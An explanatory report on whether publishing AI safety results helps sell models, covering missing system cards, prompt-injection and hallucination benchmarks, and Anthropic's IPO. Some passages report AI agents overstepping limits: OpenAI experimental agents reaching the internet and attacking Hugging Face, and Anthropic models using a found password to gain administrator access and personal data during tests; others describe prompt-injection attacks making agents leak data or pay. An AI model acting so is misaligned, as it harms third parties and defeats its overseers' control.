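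But publishing usually costs something, and later economists showed that only sellers above a certain quality will then publish. Suppose developers' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay $1 for each point of safety they expect, and publishing costs $10. If no one publishes, buyers expect 50 points and pay $50. A developer with more than 60 points can earn more than $50 after paying the $10, so it publishes. The silent developers now range from 0 to 60 and average 30, so the price of their products falls to $30, and developers above 40 publish too. The price then falls to $20, and so on.

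The process stops at a threshold t. The silent developers average t/2, and a developer exactly at the threshold earns the same either way:

t - 10 = t/2, so t = 20

Developers below 20 stay silent and the other four fifths publish.

The result changes if buyers pay only 10 cents for each point of safety, because even the safest developer then stays silent. A developer with a perfect 100 would get $10 by publishing, compared with $5 if everyone stayed silent, so it would spend $10 to gain $5. At a price of w dollars per point, developers publish if they score above 20/w. That threshold is 40 at 50 cents a point, and below 20 cents nobody publishes. Buyers may well pay less than 20 cents a point for safeguards that protect strangers, since an honest customer gains so little from them.

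For a company with millions of customers, writing a safety report costs very little per customer, but delaying a launch to finish one may cost more. If a model's lead over its rivals lasts three months, a three-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of it.

### When does silence go unpunished?

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the unraveling argument, including that buyers will pay for any improvement in quality and draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the assumption about silence in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, using a simple game in which one player could reveal private information to another or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

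On average, the informed players also predicted the others' actions fairly accurately, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld. A company might likewise stay silent because it correctly expects customers not to mind. AI customers rarely get feedback that could make them more suspicious, because someone who uses a model without a safety report may never learn what the report would have contained. But a professional buyer at a large company may be more alert than a player in an experiment.

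A few inattentive buyers can make a large difference. Suppose half of the buyers in the $1 example draw no conclusion from silence and go on expecting 50 points, and a silent developer earns the average of what the two groups would pay. The threshold is then

t - 10 = 0.5 × t/2 + 0.5 × 50, so t = 47

and nearly half of developers stay silent instead of a fifth.

Dranove and Jin describe similar behaviour in other markets. Highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones say nothing, and patients may keep believing that their hospital is above average. Restaurants have usually not published their hygiene reports until a regulation required it.

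A missing AI safety report is easy to overlook. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 without a system card of its own, and some safety researchers noticed only months later, after running the model by accident. To make such gaps more visible, Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns developers' reports into trading cards that people can compare.

Silence can also mean that the developer doesn't know the answer. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye: if some sellers don't know their own quality, those with bad results can hide among them. Suppose publishing is free, but of 200 developers only 100 have tested their models. Buyers can't tell who has tested, so a silent developer might have an average model or a bad one. The tested developers with fewer than about 41 points stay silent, because the silent group as a whole then averages

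(100 × 50 + 41 × 20.5)/141 = 41

A developer that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to test. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects for this reason.

Another assumption is that buyers can believe what a seller publishes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that they often can't. Public information rarely lets an outsider tell whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Developers who give outside assessors private access can still influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. A buyer who can't check a good safety report has less reason to pay extra for the model, so the developer gives up less by publishing nothing.

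The argument also reduces quality to a single number that a seller either reveals or hides. AI safety has many parts, so a developer can publish a long report that omits the area where its model did worst. Buyers may be even less likely to notice that omission than a missing report.

Finally, sellers may all prefer silence if disclosing a danger would put people off the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own cigarettes were less harmful. An AI developer that published a comparison of how much different models help attackers might win customers from a rival but frighten others away from AI.

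### Which releases lacked safety results?

The main cases since the start of 2025 range from no safety results at all to a report with one promised part missing:

| Release | What was missing | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Safety test results | The technical report contained none |
| OpenAI's deep research, February 2025 | System card | Published weeks later |
| xAI's Grok 3, February 2025 | Model card | Reviewers could not find one in July |
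| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, late March 2025 | Model card | Still missing on April 9, available by July |
| Meta's Llama 4, April 2025 | Figures on dangerous capabilities | The card described tests but gave no results |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 14, 2025 | System card | OpenAI said it would not publish a separate one |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | Model card | The card is dated August 20 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5, 2026 | Card for the Pro version | The card covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking |
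| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, June to September 2026 | Promised risk tiers | Still missing on September 14 |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, compared seven developers' reports in July 2025. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet model was 122 pages long, OpenAI's on o3 and o4-mini about 32, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro 17. DeepSeek's 22-page report on R1 had no pages about safety tests. Meta wrote that experts had tested whether Llama 4 could help people make weapons, but it published no scores, so readers couldn't tell whether the results were reassuring.

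xAI became more open during the year. A later comparison by the Future of Life Institute found that the Grok 4 card had results on biology, cybersecurity and deception. xAI may have been responding to customers, critics or regulators, and the card itself doesn't settle which. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba still reported almost nothing on these subjects.

A Google spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A week later, Google still hadn't published it. Google also didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

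Google also regarded the release as a preview and planned a detailed technical report once the model family was generally available. A company may reasonably save its longest report for a finished product, but Google didn't wait for general availability to let people use Gemini 2.5 Pro or to advertise its lead on common benchmarks.

According to the report, Google found that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the more serious threshold that the warning was meant to anticipate. A security agency probably would have wanted to know this early, though a company deciding whether to let its staff use the model might not have cared.

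OpenAI also released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's system card. The delay mattered because customers had already begun relying on the tool when the card came out.

### Does every release need its own report?

OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it argued that the model introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) and no new ways of interacting with it, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

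This defence has some merit. If a developer has already tested a stronger model and released it safely, a weaker one is unlikely to create a new danger of the same kind, and staff could spend the testing time on the next major release. Buyers may also be able to guess the results from the earlier model's card, and would then lose little information if the developer left them out.

However, GPT-4.1 did better than some of OpenAI's existing models on programming tests. A model can also change in ways that affect customers without becoming more dangerous to the public, for example by inventing facts or following planted instructions more often. The developer alone decides which models count as frontier models, and it has a commercial interest in that decision.

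A developer can publish a short supplement, which takes less work than a full report. OpenAI did this when it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, publishing *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) even though it said the safety measures were largely the same as for GPT-5. It could have done the same for GPT-4.1, so the effort of producing a full system card is a weak excuse for publishing nothing.

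The Pro models are a harder case. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Pro with capability scores but no separate safety results. It had explained the lack of a card for an earlier model, o3-pro, by saying that it used the same underlying model as o3, whose card contained the full safety details. The Pro versions appear to be the ordinary models with more computing power, which lets them work on several attempts at once.

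More attempts can make a system much more capable. Suppose a model solves one difficult step of a dangerous project 20% of the time. If a Pro version makes eight independent attempts and can recognise a correct one, it succeeds

1 - 0.8^8 = 0.83

or 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent and a model can't always recognise the right answer, so the true gain would be smaller. But a card for the ordinary version could still underestimate what the Pro version can do.

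OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it released GPT-5. It treated the ordinary version's safety results as good estimates for the Pro version and didn't repeat most of the tests. But it ran biology tests on the Pro version, because the ordinary version was close to a danger threshold and extra computing power could improve its results.

If the ordinary model has already crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards, those safeguards should apply to the Pro version too, and testing Pro separately matters less unless the next threshold is near. OpenAI may have reasoned this way about GPT-5.4 Pro, or tested it privately. OpenAI's existing classifiers also made serious misuse unlikely. But customers who paid for GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's strongest system, had no published test of its safety.

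### Did anyone punish the developers?

The clearest consequence has been bad press. Nolan and Kahn wrote that Google appeared to have broken promises it made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. In the White House agreement, Google pledged to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for every major public model more powerful than the existing best. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, called several companies' failure to publish these reports "particularly disappointing" because they had volunteered to do so.

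Companies seem to get more criticism for leaving out safety results when they had promised them or usually published them. Nolan and Kahn's article and TechCrunch's article on GPT-4.1 both compare the missing report with the developer's promises or usual practice. Journalists would have had less to write about if a company had never promised reports, so bad press may discourage developers from making promises as well as from breaking them.

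There are few signs of customers reacting. One OpenAI customer, Reece (2025), found the missing GPT-4.1 report "a little concerning", but said he didn't want to overreact. He valued system cards for their transparency, though he thought them imperfect. He didn't say he would stop using OpenAI's models.

Sales figures don't show an obvious penalty for leaving out safety results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 were both released without them and became popular soon after. Some of R1's customers may have wanted a safety report but accepted the uncertainty because the price was low.

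Official action is more recent, and so far it isn't a simple response to missing reports. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, a safety policy that California law now requires the company to follow. In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning an AI system escapes human direction. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the cards for the next three major releases did not include these tiers.

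The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it said remained the foundation of its approach. But the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, so the missing tiers were a substantive omission, especially for Astra, which OpenAI had advertised as the world's most aligned model.

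OpenAI did report some unflattering information, though, including a "critical" rating for Astra's cyberattack risk, the highest under the older framework. The missing tiers could be due to a dispute over which policy applied, a reluctance to rate the risk of losing control, or both.

Publishing a safety report can also draw criticism, because it gives critics something to check. OpenAI released a safety report with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In July, the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argued that companies seem to set aside their commitments when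 these conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for broken commitments, so its examples can't show how often companies keep them.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on an attack in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents reached the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

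The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight. A court has yet to decide these allegations, which concern what OpenAI said and did, not a missing system card. If the state wins, developers may conclude that making a reassuring statement is legally riskier than saying nothing. That could discourage false claims, but also some honest ones.

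### Could missing reports have cost sales that nobody saw?

These companies could still have lost customers because of a missing report. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro got 5% less use than it would have with a model card. Outsiders would still have seen only a successful launch, because its use was growing quickly from nothing and nobody can observe how fast it would have grown with a card. The available figures make a very large loss unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

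A late report allows a slightly better test. If some buyers were waiting for the report, use of the model should rise when it appears, compared with use of similar models whose reports came out on time. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Gemini 2.5 Pro or deep research. Even this test would not separate buyers' response to the results from their response to the developer finally publishing them.

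Public data also exclude many of the customers most likely to care about missing safety results. If a bank dropped a model from its shortlist because the model had no system card, that decision would not appear in OpenRouter's data, and the developer might never learn why it lost the contract.

Developers also choose when to leave safety results out, presumably when they expect few consequences. The cases in the table may therefore understate the consequences for other companies. Anthropic, for example, presents itself as unusually careful about safety, so a missing safety report on its next flagship model could hurt its reputation more than the missing Grok 3 model card hurt xAI's.

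## When has safety, or danger, helped to sell a model?

Developers advertise some safety results, usually about harm to customers, such as attacks on their AI agents or false statements in answers. Anthropic has built a reputation for caution, which may attract customers, investors and staff. A warning that a model is dangerous can also help to sell it, because it implies that the model is powerful.

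### Resistance to prompt injection

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it claimed that the model was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other leading model. In a chart in the launch post, a single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 12% to 13% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gray Swan, a security company, developed and ran the test.

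The prompt injection result suited advertising for three reasons. Prompt injection mainly harms the buyer, so the buyer has a selfish reason to care. An outside company had tried the same attacks on every model. And a good score, unlike a high refusal rate, doesn't suggest that the model will refuse the customer's own requests.

Anthropic explains how the benchmark works in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Thousands of expert testers compete to attack AI agents. Gray Swan selects attacks that have worked on several models, not only their original target, and uses them in 19 scenarios. An attack succeeds if, for example, the agent reveals confidential information or makes an unauthorised payment. Gray Swan estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in one, ten or 100 attempts.

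Mythos 5 had the best result yet seen on this benchmark. An attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. With only one attempt, the figure was 0.1% for all three models. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

1 - (1 - 0.001)^100 = 0.095

or 9.5%, almost exactly the figure for Opus 4.8. An advertisement that quoted 0.1% would be accurate, but a persistent attacker could still have nearly one chance in ten.

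The differences between the three models are also small in absolute terms. With 19 scenarios, the gap between 4.8% and 9.6% is about one scenario. Anthropic says its models have been at or near the best possible score for several releases, and that it hasn't found a good replacement that allows fair comparisons between developers. The benchmark may therefore be losing its value as a sales claim, which could be one reason Anthropic left the result out of the launch post for Fable 5.

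Anthropic's other tests use attackers who adapt to the model. They gave a less flattering picture of Mythos 5 (lower is better, and all three models reasoned before acting):

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, at least one success in 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding, share of attempts that succeeded | 0.45% | 0.0% | 7.03% |
| Using a computer, share of attempts | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% |
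| Using a web browser, share of attempts | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Web browser, with the safeguards then in use | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Web browser, with updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

For the browser test, professional attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 environments, and Anthropic counted only the planted instructions that the model saw. With the safeguards then in use, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. A company that wanted an agent to browse the web would have drawn the opposite conclusion about the two models from Gray Swan's benchmark. In response to the browser test, Anthropic developed new safeguards that stopped every attack on Mythos 5 in the test, and said it planned to add them to its products.

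Attackers in the adaptive tests practise on the test scenarios and can try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the customer has set up the agent and risks detection with every attempt. The percentages therefore don't predict how often customers will suffer an attack. Anthropic ran these tests only on its own models, so a sales team couldn't have used the results to claim an advantage over OpenAI or Google.

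### Fewer false statements

OpenAI made accuracy a selling point when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It tested the model with web search on requests typical of ChatGPT's users. GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's, and when GPT-5 reasoned first, they were about 80% less likely to contain one than o3's. These percentages come from error rates of 11.6% against 20.6%, and 4.8% against 22.0%:

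1 - 11.6/20.6 = 0.44

1 - 4.8/22.0 = 0.78

This was a large improvement, but about one answer in 20 still contained an error. OpenAI also ran the test itself and included no other company's models.

Most people who use chatbots have received a wrong answer, so they already know why fewer errors would be useful. Accuracy also counts as a capability. A model that invents fewer cases will please both a lawyer who wants a stronger model and one who wants a safer model, and neither has to give anything up.

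Outside testers compare companies' models on false statements, which the industry calls hallucinations. The software company Vectara has published a leaderboard since 2023. It has models summarise documents, then uses another AI model to find claims that the documents don't support. Artificial Analysis introduced a different test in 2025, with 6,000 questions that models must answer from memory. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it declines to answer. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't get right.

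Suppose two models each receive 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 - 40 = 10 | 40/50 = 80% |
| Model B | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30 - 10 = 20 | 10/70 = 14% |

The developers could truthfully advertise that Model A gives more correct answers and that Model B gives far fewer made-up ones. Similarly, when Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, it had the highest accuracy on the test but a hallucination rate of about 88%.

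Model B would suit a hospital that has staff to look up whatever the model declines to answer. It might do badly with the general public, since people tend to be less satisfied with a refusal than with an error they haven't noticed. A developer that wants to sell accuracy to both groups needs a model that knows more, which means competing on capability again.

The two kinds of test also measure different abilities. A model can summarise a contract faithfully and still invent a date when it answers from memory. Faithful summarising is more relevant to a company that gives the model its own documents, but a buyer who sees only "fewest hallucinations" in a sales presentation can't tell which test the claim refers to.

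### Data protection

Developers sell data protection mainly through promises. OpenAI and Anthropic tell business customers that they won't train on customer data by default, and both hire auditors to check whether they follow their own security procedures. A purchasing department can ask for the audit report and put the promise in a contract without knowing much about AI. But an audit doesn't measure how often data leaks, so buyers can't use it to rank companies as they would with a benchmark.

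Safeguards for the public can make such promises less attractive. Fable 5's 30-day data retention applied even when business customers reached the model through another company's service. Anthropic wanted the data to detect attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier checking one request at a time could miss. It promised not to train on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

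Some customers evidently disliked the change. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Fable's data retention among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026. It also lists complaints about three Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from retention. Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half that quarter, to about $17 billion. But retention mattered enough for Anthropic to discuss it in the document it filed before selling shares to the public.

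### How much is Anthropic's reputation for safety worth?

Anthropic has made safety part of its public identity more than any other large developer. It describes itself as a public benefit corporation on the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This legal form requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by what it does and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, although Mowshowitz, who reviewed the filing, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

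The website The State of AI (unconnected with OpenRouter's study of the same name) argues that talk of existential risk has been a cheap way for Anthropic to stand out from its competitors. The company's safety reputation also attracted a recent recruit called Coxon, who later told a newspaper that the safety work is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead. One recruit is only an anecdote, but it is more direct evidence than anyone has offered that high benchmark scores attract researchers.

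The best natural test of whether Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts customers came in February 2026. The company had refused to allow the American military all lawful uses of its models, because these could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Around the end of that month, Claude became the top free app in Apple's American App Store.

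The timing suggests that some people chose Claude because Anthropic had held to its limits. But the dispute was also in the news every day, and some may have downloaded the app out of curiosity. A free download brings in little money unless the user later subscribes. Claude's share of users was still small in Zou's survey that June, despite people's trust in it.

Anthropic could also lose business customers over the same dispute. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in the filing that it could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers may delay buying, decide against it, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A company that supplies the Pentagon might agree with Anthropic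 about autonomous weapons and still avoid Claude because of the legal uncertainty.

Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). So even the company with the strongest safety reputation expects capability to bring in most of the business. It concedes that its models' abilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety and tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could.

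Investors have reasons to worry about both safety failures and the safeguards meant to prevent them. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, analysts call safety central to Anthropic's brand and warn that a failure could damage business customers' trust, lead to lawsuits or bring tighter regulation. They also advise investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what Anthropic can earn from its most capable models.

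A serious failure might hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt a competitor that had promised less. As Mills notes, the company disclosed in the filing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. A customer could take the disclosure as a sign of honesty or as a reason not to give Claude access to important passwords.

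### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement attacking the company's reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

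The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they rarely agree about AI, and that some other signatories want companies to build it as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the center's own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

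According to Constantin's summary, the organisers made three charges against Anthropic. They said it warns about AI improving itself but presents this to investors as one of its main advantages. They also said that in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Mowshowitz's reading of the filing supports the first charge. He describes self-improving AI as Anthropic's core business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. That is a difficult position for a company that considers the technology dangerous, although Anthropic could consistently believe that somebody will build it and that the world would be better off if a careful company built it first. The organisers reject this belief. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, spoke of the danger of a company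 that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

Anthropic had made its argument about pauses in the filing, three weeks before the statement appeared. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but thinks slowing down is useful only if the whole industry does so. If Anthropic paused alone, its customers could move to a competitor, and the most advanced AI would still get built. But every other company can use the same argument, and then nobody pauses. A public promise to pause if others did would be more convincing, especially if an outsider could check whether the conditions had been met.

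The center's statement gives customers little help in choosing between companies. The center says that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, and it singles out Anthropic because of how the company presents itself. Someone could agree with all of it and still think Claude is safer than ChatGPT. The statement is also not a judgment on Anthropic's test results. The center helped to create Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, and Anthropic had advertised its scores on both earlier the same month.

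The attack didn't stop investors from buying. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest public offering on record. The Associated Press reported that the shares closed their first day up 17%. But most large investors had probably decided before the statement appeared, and they had also seen the revenue figures. The offering is therefore a poor test of what the safety reputation is worth or how much the critics damaged it.

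### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

A developer can also draw attention to a model by holding it back. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Some newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and that coverage brought a research model far more attention than its scores on language tests would have.

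Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and complained that they couldn't check its claims without the model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of computing time. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

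OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looks excessive now, but it could still have been honest. OpenAI could release a larger version later, but it couldn't take back a model that people had already downloaded. If a developer holds back ten models and each has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, about nine of the ten delays will look unnecessary afterwards. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it gave up little income by waiting. That makes GPT-2 a poor test of whether a company would delay a release when waiting would lose it money.

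Claude Mythos Preview is a better example. In April 2026 Anthropic released the model only to a group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, through Project Glasswing. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders needed time to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. The model was also expensive. Anthropic later priced Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and described that as less than half the price of Mythos Preview, which must therefore have cost more than $20.

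In June, Anthropic used a dangerous capability to promote a model. The launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 has "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". For the defenders in Glasswing, that ability is what Anthropic is selling, so the claim is ordinary advertising. Most readers of the post couldn't buy that ability. According to the system card, Fable 5's safeguards limited it to about the same performance as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests.

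The science examples in the post have the same problem. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 helped its experts speed up parts of drug design about tenfold and did more than a week of largely independent work in genomics. An ordinary customer who bought Fable 5 after reading about the drug designs would have paid for a model that wouldn't do that work. Anthropic explained this restriction further down the post. The examples can still influence ordinary customers, because they may reasonably expect a model that designs proteins to be good at spreadsheets.

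By the autumn, OpenAI and Google were also presenting high cybersecurity ability as a selling point, and Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected defenders first. Limited early access may have become a normal precaution, but it also signals that a model is among the most capable, so developers might hesitate to release a flagship without an early-access stage.

### Are the warnings publicity?

Critics argue that warnings like Anthropic's serve the company. Reporters cover a frightening model more eagerly than a slightly better one, customers infer that the frightening model must also be good at ordinary work, and outsiders can't check the warning while access is limited. The company can also appear prudent for delaying a model it wasn't ready to sell.

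The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 could often break into a simulated company network, which is the strongest evidence that the danger was real. A simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one with people defending it, but the institute had no model to sell. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests, so the finding also makes the April warning more credible.

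Anthropic's defenders can also argue that limited release costs money. Suppose a general release of Mythos Preview in April would have raised the company's revenue by 5% until Fable 5 came out two months later. Anthropic took in about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, so it would have given up roughly

0.05 × (2/3) × $11.6 billion = $0.39 billion

The 5% is an assumption, and the true loss could have been far smaller, because Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to serve everybody. Mills reports that the company admits it underestimated its computing needs. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic included the model in ordinary subscriptions only until June 22 and planned to charge extra after that until it had more capacity. If Anthropic couldn't have served many more customers in April, the limited release cost it little, and the publicity may have been worth more than the lost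 sales.

The filing is another way to check whether Anthropic means what it says. The State of AI argues that a warning there carries more weight than one in a launch post, because a company can be sued if it misleads investors about its risks. Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing's risk section has 69,800 words by Mills's count, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

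But the threat of lawsuits also gives a company a reason to list every danger it can think of, since investors would find it hard to sue over a risk it had disclosed. Mowshowitz drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same document, finding that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated problems with its models' behaviour as mostly routine. Both descriptions can be accurate, because most of the document's 69,800 words concern ordinary matters such as competition, regulation and the cost of computing.

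A warning can be sincere and still be good publicity, so the most useful evidence is what a company does when caution is plainly bad for business. Anthropic faced such a choice soon after launching Fable 5.

### The June suspension

Within a week of the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a notice above the launch post, it apologised and said it was working to restore access, but gave no reason for the suspension. It later announced that both models were available again. Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier before Fable 5 returned, which suggests that it was concerned about cyberattacks but doesn't establish why it withdrew the models.

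The suspension seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt. It interrupted service for companies that had begun to build on Fable 5 and used up part of the two weeks in which subscribers were supposed to get the model at no extra cost. When Mercor retested the model, the new classifier also appeared to have made it worse at some legitimate programming work.

If misuse was the reason, though, the episode also counts against Anthropic's judgement. The company had written in the launch post that its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release", and it withdrew the model within days. The episode also shows business customers that a developer may withdraw a very capable model at short notice. Customers that can't tolerate an interruption need a second model ready, perhaps from another company, and a developer that promotes its caution as an advantage has to persuade them that it is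 worth this trouble.

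## What would make safety scores a selling point?

A safety score would help sell a model if buyers could use it to compare companies, and if the person paying benefited from choosing the safer model. Companies use different tests and grade their own results, so an outsider should run the same test on all their models. The best models already refuse most harmful requests, so the test has to be hard enough to show differences between them. Models memorise published questions, so the tester should keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Few purchasing managers will read a 264-page system card, so the score has to be understandable in one sentence.

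The most important condition may be that the score measures something the buyer benefits from. Developers ran SWE-bench Verified themselves, and their models had memorised parts of it, but they kept reporting it in launch posts because customers wanted software that worked. Car crash ratings have the same advantage because the people who read them will ride in the car.

### How close do existing rankings come?

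AILuminate is a common safety test from MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include AI developers. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the test covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and unqualified medical advice, and uses AI models to judge the answers. MLCommons publishes 12,000 prompts for practice and keeps another 12,000 hidden for the official test. One of its stated aims is to inform purchasers.

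The grades run from Poor to Excellent. Most compare a system with a reference built from two of the safest small open-weight models. A Good system gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many harmful answers as the reference, and a Very Good one gives fewer than half as many. An Excellent system gives harmful answers less than 0.1% of the time.

Suppose the reference gives 120 harmful answers to the 12,000 hidden prompts. A system with 55 and a system with 15 would both be graded Very Good, although the first gives nearly four times as many harmful answers. With so many prompts, chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, but a buyer who saw only the grades would miss it.

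A grade can also fall while the system stays the same. A system with 110 harmful answers would be Good against that reference. If better small models cut the reference's count to 70, the same system would have 1.57 times as many and drop to Fair. Updating the reference keeps the scale from saturating, but it can also leave the grade in an old advertisement out of date.

The named English results cover 15 systems from 2024, and none was rated Excellent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated Very Good, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were rated Good. Mistral Large was rated Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its answers, so a developer can improve its rating by adding a safeguard. However, these systems are too old for the results to help anyone choosing a model at the end of 2026.

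MLCommons also ran a draft jailbreak test on 39 systems. None scored above "Good" under attack, and all but four did worse than they had without one. MLCommons removed the systems' names, so developers couldn't advertise the results and buyers couldn't act on them. It had good reason to do so, since it considered the graders' error rates still unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. It planned a full version of the test for early 2026.

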